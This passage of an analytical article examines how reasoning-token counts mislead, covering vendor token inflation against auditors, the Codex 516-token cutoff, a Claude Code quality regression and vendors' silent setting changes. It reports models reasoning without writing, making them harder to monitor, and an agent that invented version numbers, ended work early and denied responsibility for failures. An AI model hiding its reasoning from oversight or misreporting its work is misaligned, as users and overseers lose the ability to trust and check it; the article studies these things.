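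An error like this would make an estimate of reasoning based on output tokens far too high. In the chess example, subtracting the four-token answer leaves more than 466,000 tokens of supposed reasoning, about 22 times the probable amount. The error would also exaggerate differences between questions, because longer reasoning has more pieces. By Ben_B's formula, 512 reasoning tokens would appear as about 1,024 and 5,120 as about 33,280, so a tenfold difference would look more than thirtyfold.

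The error could also make a model's reasoning appear to change over time. Ben_B found that o3's counts went from correct to inflated within four minutes on May 29, though his software hadn't changed. In a log of output tokens, o3 would appear to reason more from that evening. Comparing the output count with the sum of the reasoning tokens and the visible answer's tokens would have exposed the error.

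Even correctly recorded token counts can mislead when the tokenizer changes, because the new one may split the same text into more tokens. For example, an increase from 1,000 reasoning tokens in Opus 4.6 to 1,350 in Opus 4.7 might mean no additional reasoning. A bare answer of 13 tokens could also become one of 17 or 18 and cross the fixed 16-token threshold. Sending the same text to both versions and comparing the input counts gives a rough conversion rate, although hidden reasoning may not convert at the same rate as ordinary text.

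### Can an outsider audit the count?

Several researchers have looked for ways to check hidden token counts without seeing the reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an auditor should ask whether the count is reasonable for the question and answer, and whether the hidden tokens contributed to the result. These checks are meant to catch a dishonest vendor that adds tokens to a bill without improving the answer.

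*CoIn* (2025) proposes that the vendor commit to its hidden text through a hash tree, a set of digital fingerprints that makes later changes detectable. A trusted auditor then checks the number of tokens and whether the text is relevant to the answer. In experiments, this detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes PALACE, which predicts reasoning length from the question and answer and flags reported counts that differ too much from its prediction.

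In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest vendor could defeat both methods. Against CoIn, they repeated a model's genuine reasoning many times, and the copies passed because they were as relevant as the original. This inflated the token count by 1,469% on average, which would turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. Adding the word "boxed" to the end of an answer raised PALACE's predicted reasoning length by an average of 82 tokens.

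Showing the user the full reasoning did not solve the problem either. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and a vendor could exploit this to overreport token counts by about 51% without being caught by a third, statistical method. Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence the vendor doesn't control, such as evidence from secure hardware or from a third party that reruns the model.

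These experiments show that vendors could inflate token counts, but not that any vendor has. Benchmark testers therefore generally cannot use a vendor's own records to confirm a hidden count. Response times, which helped expose the GPT-5.6 discrepancy, are a crude independent check, but they also depend on how busy the servers are.

### Zero reasoning tokens

A zero in the reasoning token field shows only that the vendor recorded no reasoning separate from the answer. Ariel and colleagues sent Qwen4-Max 39,300 requests with its reasoning mode off. A third of the requests asked the model to think step by step, but Alibaba, the vendor, billed no reasoning tokens for any of the 39,300.

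On a sample of 100 MATH-500 questions, Qwen4-Max scored 83.9% with forced answers, 95.5% with requested answers and 98.9% with chain-of-thought. A log of reasoning tokens would show zero in all three conditions, despite the 15-point difference in accuracy. Total output tokens would differ between the conditions, because the model put its working in the visible answer.

If an API omits the reasoning token count at some effort levels and the testing software stores the blank as zero, the model will appear to have answered directly when it may have reasoned at length. The tester should mark the count as unknown and estimate it from the total output.

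A reasoning token count of zero is most convincing when the visible answer is only a few words long. If the total output count is consistent with an answer that short, the tester has good evidence that the model wrote out no reasoning anywhere.

### Short counts and unwritten reasoning

A response with only a few reasoning tokens may not contain any reasoning in the ordinary sense. When Nous Research asked which continent Brazil is on, gpt-oss-120b's hidden text just repeated the question and gave the answer. A tester who treats any response with at least one reasoning token as evidence of reasoning would overstate how often the model reasoned.

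On the tests in the main experiment by Ariel and colleagues, responses of 16 tokens or fewer in total almost always contained no intermediate step. Such a short response does not show that the question was easy or that the model guessed, because a model performs many calculations to produce each token and can work out part of a solution without writing it down.

Newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, including their reliance on visible reasoning for hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would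 take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

If a new version writes half as much as the old one and scores the same, it may be solving more of each problem without writing. Forcing the model to answer without written steps leaves this unwritten reasoning in place, so the test measures only the benefit of writing the reasoning out.

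### Long counts and wasted tokens

A high token count, if it is accurate, shows that the model generated a lot of text, but that text may be useless. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B got stuck in loops on 93% of the MATH-500 problems and repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Its average token count would have suggested that it was reasoning very hard, but it scored 7.9%, compared with between 44% and 52% with thinking off and the same token limit.

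Responses that reach the token limit need their own category in the plot. Some may contain useful but unfinished reasoning and others thousands of copies of the same sentence, but the token count is the same in both cases.

Even among ordinary responses, longer ones are often less accurate. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested eight combinations of open models and effort levels on four mathematics and science benchmarks in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026). They generated 25 responses to each question, sorted them into five groups by length and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between length and accuracy was negative in 29 of the 32 cases and averaged −0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1.

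This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. The groups appear to combine responses to different questions, and hard questions tend to produce both longer responses and more mistakes. Each correlation was also calculated from only five groups. The negative correlations are compatible with the finding that raising the effort level often improves a score, because Chen and colleagues compared responses within the same effort level. All three positive correlations came from gpt-oss-120b at low effort, where the longer responses may have been the ones that contained enough reasoning.

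Chen and colleagues instead propose a measure based on the model's internal calculations. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and the researchers recorded its provisional prediction after each one. If the prediction settled only in roughly the last 15% of the layers, they called the token deep-thinking. The correlation between the share of deep-thinking tokens and accuracy averaged 0.69, but it was negative in two of the 32 cases. Outside testers cannot use this measure on closed commercial models because they have no access to the internal calculations.

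For those models, running the same question several times at lower effort is the practical way to find out whether a long response was worthwhile. If the model still answers correctly with a tenth of the tokens, most of the original reasoning was unnecessary for that answer.

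## What do token logs from coding agents show?

Coding agents generate far more token counts than most benchmarks do. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code save records of their sessions on the user's computer, so one heavy user can collect hundreds of thousands of entries. In 2026, two users examined their own records and concluded that the models were often reasoning too little.

### The spike at 516 tokens

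In late June 2026, a developer posting as vguptaa45 filed issue 30364 in the public code repository for Codex. The developer had counted reasoning tokens in 390,195 responses from 865 sessions with several OpenAI models, and 3,363 of the responses used exactly 516. GPT-5.5 produced 19.3% of all the responses but 82.0% of the 516-token ones. The counts also peaked at 1,034 and 1,552 tokens.

The article *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) gives a rate of 44.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for the other models. The 44.0% is not the share of all GPT-5.5 responses that stopped at 516 tokens, because the other figures rule that out.

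| | GPT-5.5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | about 75,300 | about 314,900 |
| Responses with exactly 516 reasoning tokens | about 2,760 | about 605 |
| Share of all responses | 3.7% | 0.19% |
| Reported rate | 44.0% | 1.3% |
| Number of responses that would give the reported rate | about 6,270 | about 46,600 |

The 44.0% must be a share of about 6,270 responses, which is 8% of GPT-5.5's total. These are most likely the responses with at least 516 reasoning tokens, since a coding agent takes many small steps that need far fewer, such as opening a file. If so, GPT-5.5 went past 516 tokens in fewer than 5% of its responses, while the other models did so in almost 15%. GPT-5.5 may have reasoned less in general, or the developer may have given it different work.

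As a share of all responses, the 516-token count was still 19 times as common in GPT-5.5 as in the other models, a difference far too large to be chance. Earlier models also produced it. By the measure used for the 44.0% figure, the rate was 19.8% for GPT-5.4, 0.34% for GPT-5.2 and zero for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The article also describes the problem as worsening, from 0.11% in February to 4.25% in April and 53.30% in May, before falling to 35.84% in June. But Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5 as a new release on April 24, so the February and March figures must come from older models. The jump in May probably reflects the developer's move to GPT-5.5 and is not evidence that any one model changed.

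### Ten runs of one problem

The developer could not tell from token counts alone whether the short responses were wrong. During a Hacker News discussion of the issue, a user called nsingh2 ran the same hard problem ten times. The four runs that stopped at exactly 516 reasoning tokens were all wrong, and the six that used between 6,000 and 8,000 were all right. If length and correctness were unrelated, the four wrong answers would all come from the four short runs only once in 210 tries, on average.

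The model scored 60% on a problem that it solved every time it reasoned at length. Every run used the same problem, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result.

Something probably ended the reasoning in these four runs before it was complete, because they all stopped at the same token. A mistaken shortcut could also explain both the errors and the early stops, since a model might stop once it has an answer, but shortcuts should end at various lengths. Ten runs of one problem cannot show how often this happens on other work.

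### Why 516?

The three peaks are exactly 518 tokens apart, and they fit a simple formula:

reasoning tokens = 518 × number of pieces − 2

One piece gives 516 tokens, two give 1,034 and three give 1,552. Each additional piece adds 518 tokens, which is six more than 512, a common block size in computing.

A test response from the GPT-5.6 billing dispute supports this reading. It had seven pieces and 3,624 tokens, exactly the count the formula gives for seven pieces. One match in a different model is weak evidence, but a response that ended at a random point would fit the formula only about once in 518 times. The number 516 therefore probably comes from how OpenAI's system divides up reasoning rather than from the developer's tasks.

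It is still unclear why the reasoning stops after one piece. Two Hacker News users suggested that the system sorts tasks into budget tiers and cuts off reasoning at the lowest tier for those it classifies as easy. Alternatively, the model itself may determine at the end of each piece whether to continue, and stop too often. Some users reported that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt brought back longer reasoning, but the article gives no figures for this, and the phrase could work under either explanation.

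The developer who filed the issue did not claim to have proved that OpenAI was cutting reasoning short. OpenAI had given no official explanation by July 9, when the article appeared.

### The Claude Code sessions

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 in Anthropic's repository for Claude Code. She called the program "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and Fortune (2026) reported her complaint as part of a wider backlash among heavy users.

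Laurenzo filed the issue, but Ben Vanik analyzed the data, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). Vanik posted the full text as benvanik (2026) in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. He describes the data as his own and credits Claude with writing the report.

The sample runs from January 30 to April 1, 2026. It contains 6,852 session files from four systems-programming projects, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, which contain Claude's reasoning. Only 7,146 of the blocks had readable text, because Claude Code began hiding reasoning on March 5 and hid all of it from March 12.

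Vanik estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the signature, a string of characters that accompanies each block. In blocks with readable text, the correlation between signature length and text length was 0.971.

According to McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the signature contains the encrypted reasoning, while the readable text is a summary. Vanik's character counts therefore measure something closer to summary length, and the full reasoning may have been much longer. The signature is probably still good enough to show a trend. Vanik's estimate hardly changed when the text disappeared, which suggests that signature length did not depend on whether Claude Code displayed the reasoning.

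| Period | Estimated median length of a thinking block |
|---|---|
| January 30 to February 8 | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 characters |
| March 1 to 5 | 560 characters |
| From March 12 | 600 characters |

Claude's behavior changed over the same two months. Vanik counted how many files Claude read per edit, how often it edited a file it had not recently read, and how often he had to interrupt it.

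| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 | Mar 24 – Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits without a recent read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Reversals such as "oh wait" per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

Vanik concludes that Claude needs long reasoning to plan and check its work, and that without it, Claude takes the easiest available action. This is plausible and fits Sun and colleagues' finding that coding agents verify their work more at higher effort.

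### What Anthropic said

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on April 6 as bcherny. He said hiding the reasoning affected only the display, not how much Claude reasoned, and named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Anthropic made adaptive reasoning the default when it launched Opus 4.6 on February 9, and changed the model's default effort to medium on March 3. Cherny called medium the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users. Users could reverse both changes in their settings.

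About five hours after this reply, Cherny commented on five conversations that another user, JamesSwift, had sent in. He confirmed that all five had run at high effort. In them, Claude had invented a version number for a payment service's API, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. Cherny wrote that the turns with these inventions "had zero reasoning emitted", while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He blamed adaptive reasoning for allotting too little reasoning to certain turns.

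This evidence is unusually direct, because Anthropic can see reasoning records that outsiders cannot. It also shows that high effort did not prevent Claude from skipping reasoning where it was needed. But JamesSwift had picked these conversations because they went wrong. To measure how risky it is to skip reasoning, one would also have to count the turns on which Claude skipped it and was right. There may have been hundreds of these, since opening a file or running a test rarely takes much thought.

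Cherny suggested turning adaptive reasoning off. JamesSwift tried this and reported similarly poor results, including one session in which Claude repeatedly corrected itself. Two other users said turning it off made a large difference. None of the three ran the same task with adaptive reasoning both on and off.

Shortly before Cherny's first reply in the Hacker News thread *Issue*, Vanik, posting as noxa, rejected the settings as an explanation because the decline persisted at max effort with adaptive reasoning disabled. He blamed a hidden limit on subscription plans and said that Claude was reasoning at about a tenth of its former depth. The figure in his own table is about a quarter. His report does not separate the sessions by setting, so readers cannot check whether the settings mattered.

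### Does shorter reasoning explain the decline?

The first drop in Vanik's estimates fits the date of Cherny's first change. If adaptive reasoning became the default on February 9, we would expect shorter blocks in late February. But the launch of Opus 4.6 also changed the model, so at least some of the logs from the "good" period probably came from an older Claude.

The median length of a block is also an incomplete measure of reasoning. A turn on which Claude skips reasoning presumably leaves no block, so the median doesn't reflect the failures that Cherny described. The median would also fall without any drop in total reasoning if Claude replaced one long block with several short ones between tool calls.

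The later deterioration is harder to attribute to shorter reasoning. Interruptions tripled after March 8 and then nearly doubled again, but the estimated median reasoning length rose slightly, from 560 characters in early March to 600 from March 12 onward. Vanik's analysis by time of day shows a similar pattern. After March 8, the median rose from 553 to 589 characters during working hours and fell from 607 to 485 in the evenings and at night, a modest drop compared with February's.

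According to his report, Claude was already reasoning at less length and reading fewer files per edit by late February, before Claude Code hid any reasoning. These dates do not support the link he draws at the start of the report between the decline and the hiding of reasoning.

Updates to the program are another possible cause. Anthropic later traced some of the complaints to changes in Claude Code, including a bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning during a session. A bug like that could make an agent forgetful and repetitive without shortening any single block of reasoning.

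### One user's changing workload

Both the software and Vanik's work changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. One commenter on *Issue* pointed out that the codebase had also changed. Claude had helped add 191,000 lines in a single weekend, and later sessions had to work with that code. An agent might perform worse in a large, hastily written codebase even with the same amount of reasoning.

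The good period also had only about 1,160 edits, judging by Vanik's count of 72 edits without a recent read, or 6.2% of the total. Each of the next two periods had more than 14,000. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, before adaptive reasoning became the default. Since this ratio fell by 70% in a week without either of Cherny's changes, it must depend heavily on the kind of work.

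Vanik lost most of his January logs, which might have shown what was normal, and his February records may also be incomplete. He reports only 1,498 API requests for all of February, but his edit counts imply about 16,000 tool calls by February 12, or more than ten per request. If requests are missing, the reported 80-fold rise from February to March is much too high.

Some of the most quoted figures are weaker still. Vanik wrote a script that stops Claude from ending its work early or denying responsibility for a failure, and reports that it fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But he describes the script as a response to the decline, and he added each phrase it detects after Claude had used it. If the script did not exist before March 8, it could not have fired then. The five categories also add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, neither of which matches the reported 173.

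Vanik reports that the word "simplest" became 642% more frequent in his own prompts, rising from about 0.01 to 0.09 uses per 1,000 words, or roughly 18 uses in all. Claude's use of the word rose from 2.7 to 6.3 per 1,000 tool calls. Agent Hypervisor repeats the 642% figure but wrongly attributes it to Claude.

Interruptions also depend on the user, since someone who suspects that a model has become worse will watch it more closely and stop it sooner. Vanik also chose March 8 as the dividing line partly because users were complaining by then, and choosing a date this way tends to exaggerate a before-and-after difference.

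The hundreds of comments on the thread do not solve this problem, because people with a complaint are more likely to comment. Still, several heavy users said they had noticed no decline. Most of them broke their work into small, well-specified tasks, which less reasoning may not have harmed. Another commenter linked to an independent tracker that showed no issue.

In *Claude Code EAP Report*, shcv used a small Claude model to label 2,837 tasks from one user's sessions by type and complexity, so that similar tasks could be compared. According to the report, this is still not a controlled experiment. It also includes 529 statistical comparisons, and about 26 would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold.

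### What a controlled rerun would add

A rerun gives the model the same tasks under conditions the tester chooses. One commenter tried a version of this by asking Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to plan the same change to the same code, both at high effort. Opus 4.6 took twice as long and produced an unusable plan. But it apparently referred to notes it had saved from an earlier failed attempt, so the two models did not start from the same point.

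For Claude Code, a tester could avoid this as follows:

1. Choose a few dozen tasks with automatic tests, and restore the code to its original state before every run.
2. Clear the agent's saved notes and keep the version of Claude Code fixed.
3. Run each task several times in each of four conditions: adaptive reasoning on or off, at medium or high effort.
4. Record the total reasoning per task, the turns without any reasoning and whether the final code passes.

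This would separate the effects of Cherny's two changes, which can't be done from the logs. If pass rates were the same in all four conditions, neither setting could account for much of the decline on those tasks. A reader of Cherny's reply asked whether Vanik had compared the same prompts on a subscription and through the API. That comparison would test Vanik's claim about a hidden limit on subscriptions.

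The simplest test for Codex is to add "THIS IS HARD" to a randomly chosen half of the runs. If 8 of 20 ordinary runs stopped at 516 tokens, the same rate as in the small replication, and none of the 20 runs with the phrase did, a difference that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. If accuracy also rose with the phrase, the early stops would probably be causing the errors. The problems have to be hard enough to trigger the stops, because at the 3.7% rate in the full log, ten ordinary requests would show no stop at 516 about two-thirds of the time.

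A rerun can test only the service as it is on that day. To find out whether Claude had become worse since February, Vanik could have taken tasks from his February logs, restored the code as it was then, and given the same prompts again. He would have needed to choose the tasks at random, because February's most impressive successes probably involved some luck and would tend to look worse on a second attempt even if nothing had changed.

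## What have vendors changed under an unchanged model name?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed how much their products reason without changing the model's name. Most of the confirmed changes applied to apps and coding programs rather than the API, so a benchmark run through the API would not have reflected them. Users have reported other changes that the vendors have not confirmed.

### The GPT-5 router breaks on launch day

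ChatGPT's router stopped working on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been down "for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) list new features for that week but do not mention the failure.

Altman did not explain where the affected messages went. Since GPT-5 seemed less capable, many hard questions probably went to the fast model. The API had no router, so the failure should not have affected developers using it. Someone who tested ChatGPT on launch day and again two days later could have recorded a large improvement without any new model.

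In the same post, OpenAI announced a deliberate change to the router's "decision boundary", which determines when a message goes to the reasoning model, so ChatGPT did not return to its launch settings after the repair. On August 12, OpenAI let users choose among Auto, Fast and Thinking.

### Free users lose the router

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select Thinking from a menu to use the reasoning model. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of the release note that announced GPT-5.2. Because the new model arrived at the same time as the switching change, a before-and-after comparison of free ChatGPT would mix the two effects.

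OpenAI said it made the change to "maximize choice", but this explanation is weak because the release note indicates that free users could already select Thinking by hand. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives a more convincing one. In four months, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but it had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because people preferred quick answers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money, which could also be true.

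If the 7% refers to messages, removing the router left most free conversations unchanged. The loss mainly affected questions the router had judged difficult, where reasoning was most likely to help. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a configuration panel as a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". This is probably why Raschka could no longer find the automatic mode in the menu.

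ChatGPT sometimes routed messages to a different model even when the user had selected one by hand. In 2025, it sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. From October 3, if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, these parts went to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead. OpenAI said the updated model handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. A researcher who selected the same model in September and October to test ChatGPT's responses to distress might therefore have tested two different models.

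### Less thinking under the same label

OpenAI has also changed the thinking levels that ChatGPT subscribers can select. All the changes in the table are confirmed.

| Date of change | What changed in ChatGPT | When the release notes disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| September 17, 2025 | Standard became the default for GPT-5 Thinking; Plus users had previously had Extended | Same day |
| January 10, 2026 | Standard and Light got less thinking time in GPT-5.2 Thinking | February 4 |
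| January 10, 2026 | Extended also got less, by mistake | February 4 |
| February 3, 2026 | Standard got slightly less again | February 4 |
| February 4, 2026 | Extended returned to its earlier level | Same day |

A Plus user who disliked the September change could undo it by selecting Extended. The January cuts changed the levels themselves, so a subscriber who selected Standard both before and after January 10 got less thinking from the same model. OpenAI disclosed this 25 days later but did not say how much thinking time it had removed. It said that users preferred faster responses and that it adjusts these levels after experiments.

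The accidental cut to Extended lasted the same 25 days. A tester who measured GPT-5.2 Thinking at that level in early January and again two weeks later could have found a decline. OpenAI warns that thinking time is not comparable between models because it tunes each one separately, and the January cuts show that thinking time may not be comparable between dates for the same model either.

OpenAI also updates models without renaming them. It changed GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, in ChatGPT and the API. On August 6, it gave Plus and Pro users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats, along with a slider for how much thought goes into a response. It left its coding program, Codex, unchanged, so the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" appears to have covered two versions at once. In an early system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it keeps revising models after launch, so its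 newer scores for older models may differ slightly from those it first published.

The smaller models that take over when a user reaches a usage limit do not appear in the menu. OpenAI replaced one of them on April 9, 2026, and again on July 6.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic published its most detailed account of such changes, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on April 23, 2026, after weeks of complaints and two analyses of users' own session logs. The account traces the complaints to three causes.

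| Change | Dates in effect | Models affected | Anthropic's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits and slower use of subscribers' allowances |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster return to idle sessions |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Fewer output tokens |

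The problems affected Claude Code, Cowork (an agent for general office work), and the Claude Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own agents. Anthropic says the problems did not affect the API.

Anthropic lowered the default effort value that Claude Code sends with every request, but did not change the model. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Medium effort also avoided occasional waits so long that the program seemed frozen.

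Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. Many people never change a default, so this does not show that they preferred medium. On April 6, Cherny, posting as bcherny, still planned only to test high effort as the default for business customers. The next day, Anthropic restored high as the default for everyone, and it later called the March change "the wrong tradeoff". By April 23, the default for Opus 4.7 was xhigh, one level above Opus 4.6's original default.

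The bug affected Claude's memory. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. It also uses a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, to reduce the processing each new request needs. The cache expires when a session sits idle, and the next request then has to process the whole conversation again. For a conversation of 900,000 tokens, that one request could use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance, according to Cherny's explanation in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

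To reduce this cost, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, Claude Code deleted it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude also lost its reasoning about the task in progress. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The constant deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers used up their allowances unusually fast, a problem the change was supposed to reduce.

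The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final responses, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ calls this a 3% drop in quality, but the evaluation was one of a broader set, and Anthropic gives no figures for the others.

The instruction was in effect for the first four days of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, when many users were forming an opinion of the model. It probably did not contribute to the model's low score on MRCR v2, the long-conversation test, because Anthropic did not add the instruction to the API.

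### Was the new default silent?

Anthropic had told users about the lower default in several ways. When the change took effect, a dialog in Claude Code explained the reason and let users opt out, and the program displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. A spokesperson said the changelog also listed the change. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a March 6 X post in which Cherny told users how to switch levels.

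In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) nevertheless wrote that Anthropic had "quietly" made the change, and reported that many users felt the company had not highlighted it. One of them, posting as richardjennings in reply to Cherny, learned of the new default only after "the quality of output nosedived" and estimated that he had lost a day's work.

The effort change was therefore not "silent", but a notice in the program does not reach everyone. If Claude Code runs in an automated process, nobody may be watching when the dialog appears. Some people who knew about the default could not change it. According to Nolan, Pro subscribers using Cowork or the desktop version of Claude had no way to do so in mid-April.

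The criticism is stronger for the instruction to write less. A commenter quoted by InfoQ called it deceptive to change a system prompt (a product's standing instructions to the model) after publishing benchmarks that used an older one. That objection applies to scores obtained with Claude Code's own prompt, but not to API scores, which do not depend on that prompt. InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the instruction was still present after April 20, which contradicts Anthropic's account.

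In an interview with LeadDev, technology executive Rajesh Jethwa welcomed Anthropic's explanation but pointed out that it came about seven weeks after the first change and only days after the last fix. By then, some customers had canceled their subscriptions, and others told Fortune that they felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected different users on different dates, so the complaints followed no clear pattern. Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

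The tests had shown a small loss of intelligence at lower effort before the change, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. An average over many tasks can also hide a larger loss on the hardest ones, which matter most to the heavy users who complained.

The reasoning bug was much harder to catch because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An evaluation that starts each task in a new session would never trigger it. Even a test of real sessions might have shown little effect. If the bug affected 5% of sessions and reduced their success rate from 80% to 40%, failures in those sessions would triple, but the overall success rate would fall only from 80% to 78%.

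Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to notice. One ran only inside Anthropic and changed how the system queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff did not see it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software tests. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the same code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

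Anthropic tested the instruction to write less internally for several weeks, and its usual evaluations showed no decline. The 3% drop appeared only when the company ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. A drop that small is also hard to detect. If 3% means three percentage points and the model normally passes about 70% of the tasks, a comparison of two independent runs would need roughly 3,700 tasks in each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, but a small test could still easily miss the drop.

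Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually. Gradual introduction limits the damage from a mistake, but for a time, two people using the same model in the same program may get different behavior.

### Reports from users

In May 2026, Heavy, the deepest of the four thinking levels in ChatGPT Pro, disappeared from the website for some subscribers but not others. aiscroll's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints* (2026) reported the change on May 22, when OpenAI's help pages still listed the option and the company had announced nothing.

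On June 10, OpenAI introduced a new menu for Plus and Pro users that renamed Heavy to Extra High, Extended to High and Standard to Medium, and removed Light, the shallowest level. The May reports probably came from an early stage of this redesign, though OpenAI has not confirmed a connection. Some subscribers may therefore have been without the deepest level for nearly three weeks, but OpenAI did not remove it permanently. Extra High may not reason as much as Heavy did.

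In the OpenAI forum thread *Model selection not being honored*, a user reported choosing GPT-5.2 Thinking with Extended thinking and getting what looked like answers from the Instant model, most reliably for translation, grammar corrections and changes of style. A model that adjusts its own reasoning might well reason very little on such tasks, so this could happen without a hidden switch to another model. Any cases between January 10 and February 4 could also have come from the accidental cut to Extended thinking.

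Similarly, according to InfoQ, some Claude Code users complained on Reddit that the program passed parts of their work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. Anthropic's April account does not discuss this.

### A number that the model reports

In July 2026, users reported that a hidden effort value for GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen from 960 to 128. A value that users extract by prompting the model is weak evidence on its own, but it may be real. OpenAI's open-weight models receive their effort level as text in the prompt, and a model can often repeat such text. Vendors also use numeric values behind their effort labels. For example, Cherny revealed that "medium" in Claude Code stood for an effort value of 85.

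A model can also invent a plausible number or repeat one suggested by the question. Its answers about its own settings may come from published articles. When an analyst asked Claude about the complaints in April, it replied that Anthropic had reduced default thinking "across all surfaces including claude.ai", as Axios reported. Anthropic's list of affected products omits the ordinary Claude app.

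The evidence is stronger if many users get the same number in new conversations without suggesting it, and if the number changes when they select another level. This would suggest that the value is in the prompt, but it would not show how much reasoning the value produces. A fall from 960 to 128 is a reduction of 87%, but reasoning need not fall by the same proportion, and OpenAI could have changed the scale. Nobody could have guessed that Cherny's 85 meant medium without knowing the scale. Reasoning-token counts for the same questions before and after the change would be much better evidence.

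### Tests on some customers

Users claimed in August 2026 that Anthropic was testing weaker effort levels in Claude Code. Vendors do run experiments on some customers. Fortune reported that Anthropic's head of growth described one change that spring as a test on around 2% of new sign-ups. But worse results on one account are not enough to show that the account is in an experiment, since the same model can do well on one attempt and badly on the next.

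Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends the effort value with each request, so users could in principle record their requests and compare them across accounts. This would reveal a different setting, but not a change in how Anthropic's servers or models respond to the same setting.

In a Hacker News thread that ramoz started in March 2026 about an earlier test in Claude Code, the user SlinkyOnStairs argued that such experiments ruin any study of how well the program works in an organization over time. Anyone could dismiss a poor result by suggesting that an experiment had given the participants a worse version of the program, or a good result by suggesting that it had given them a better one.

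### Should a named setting keep its meaning?

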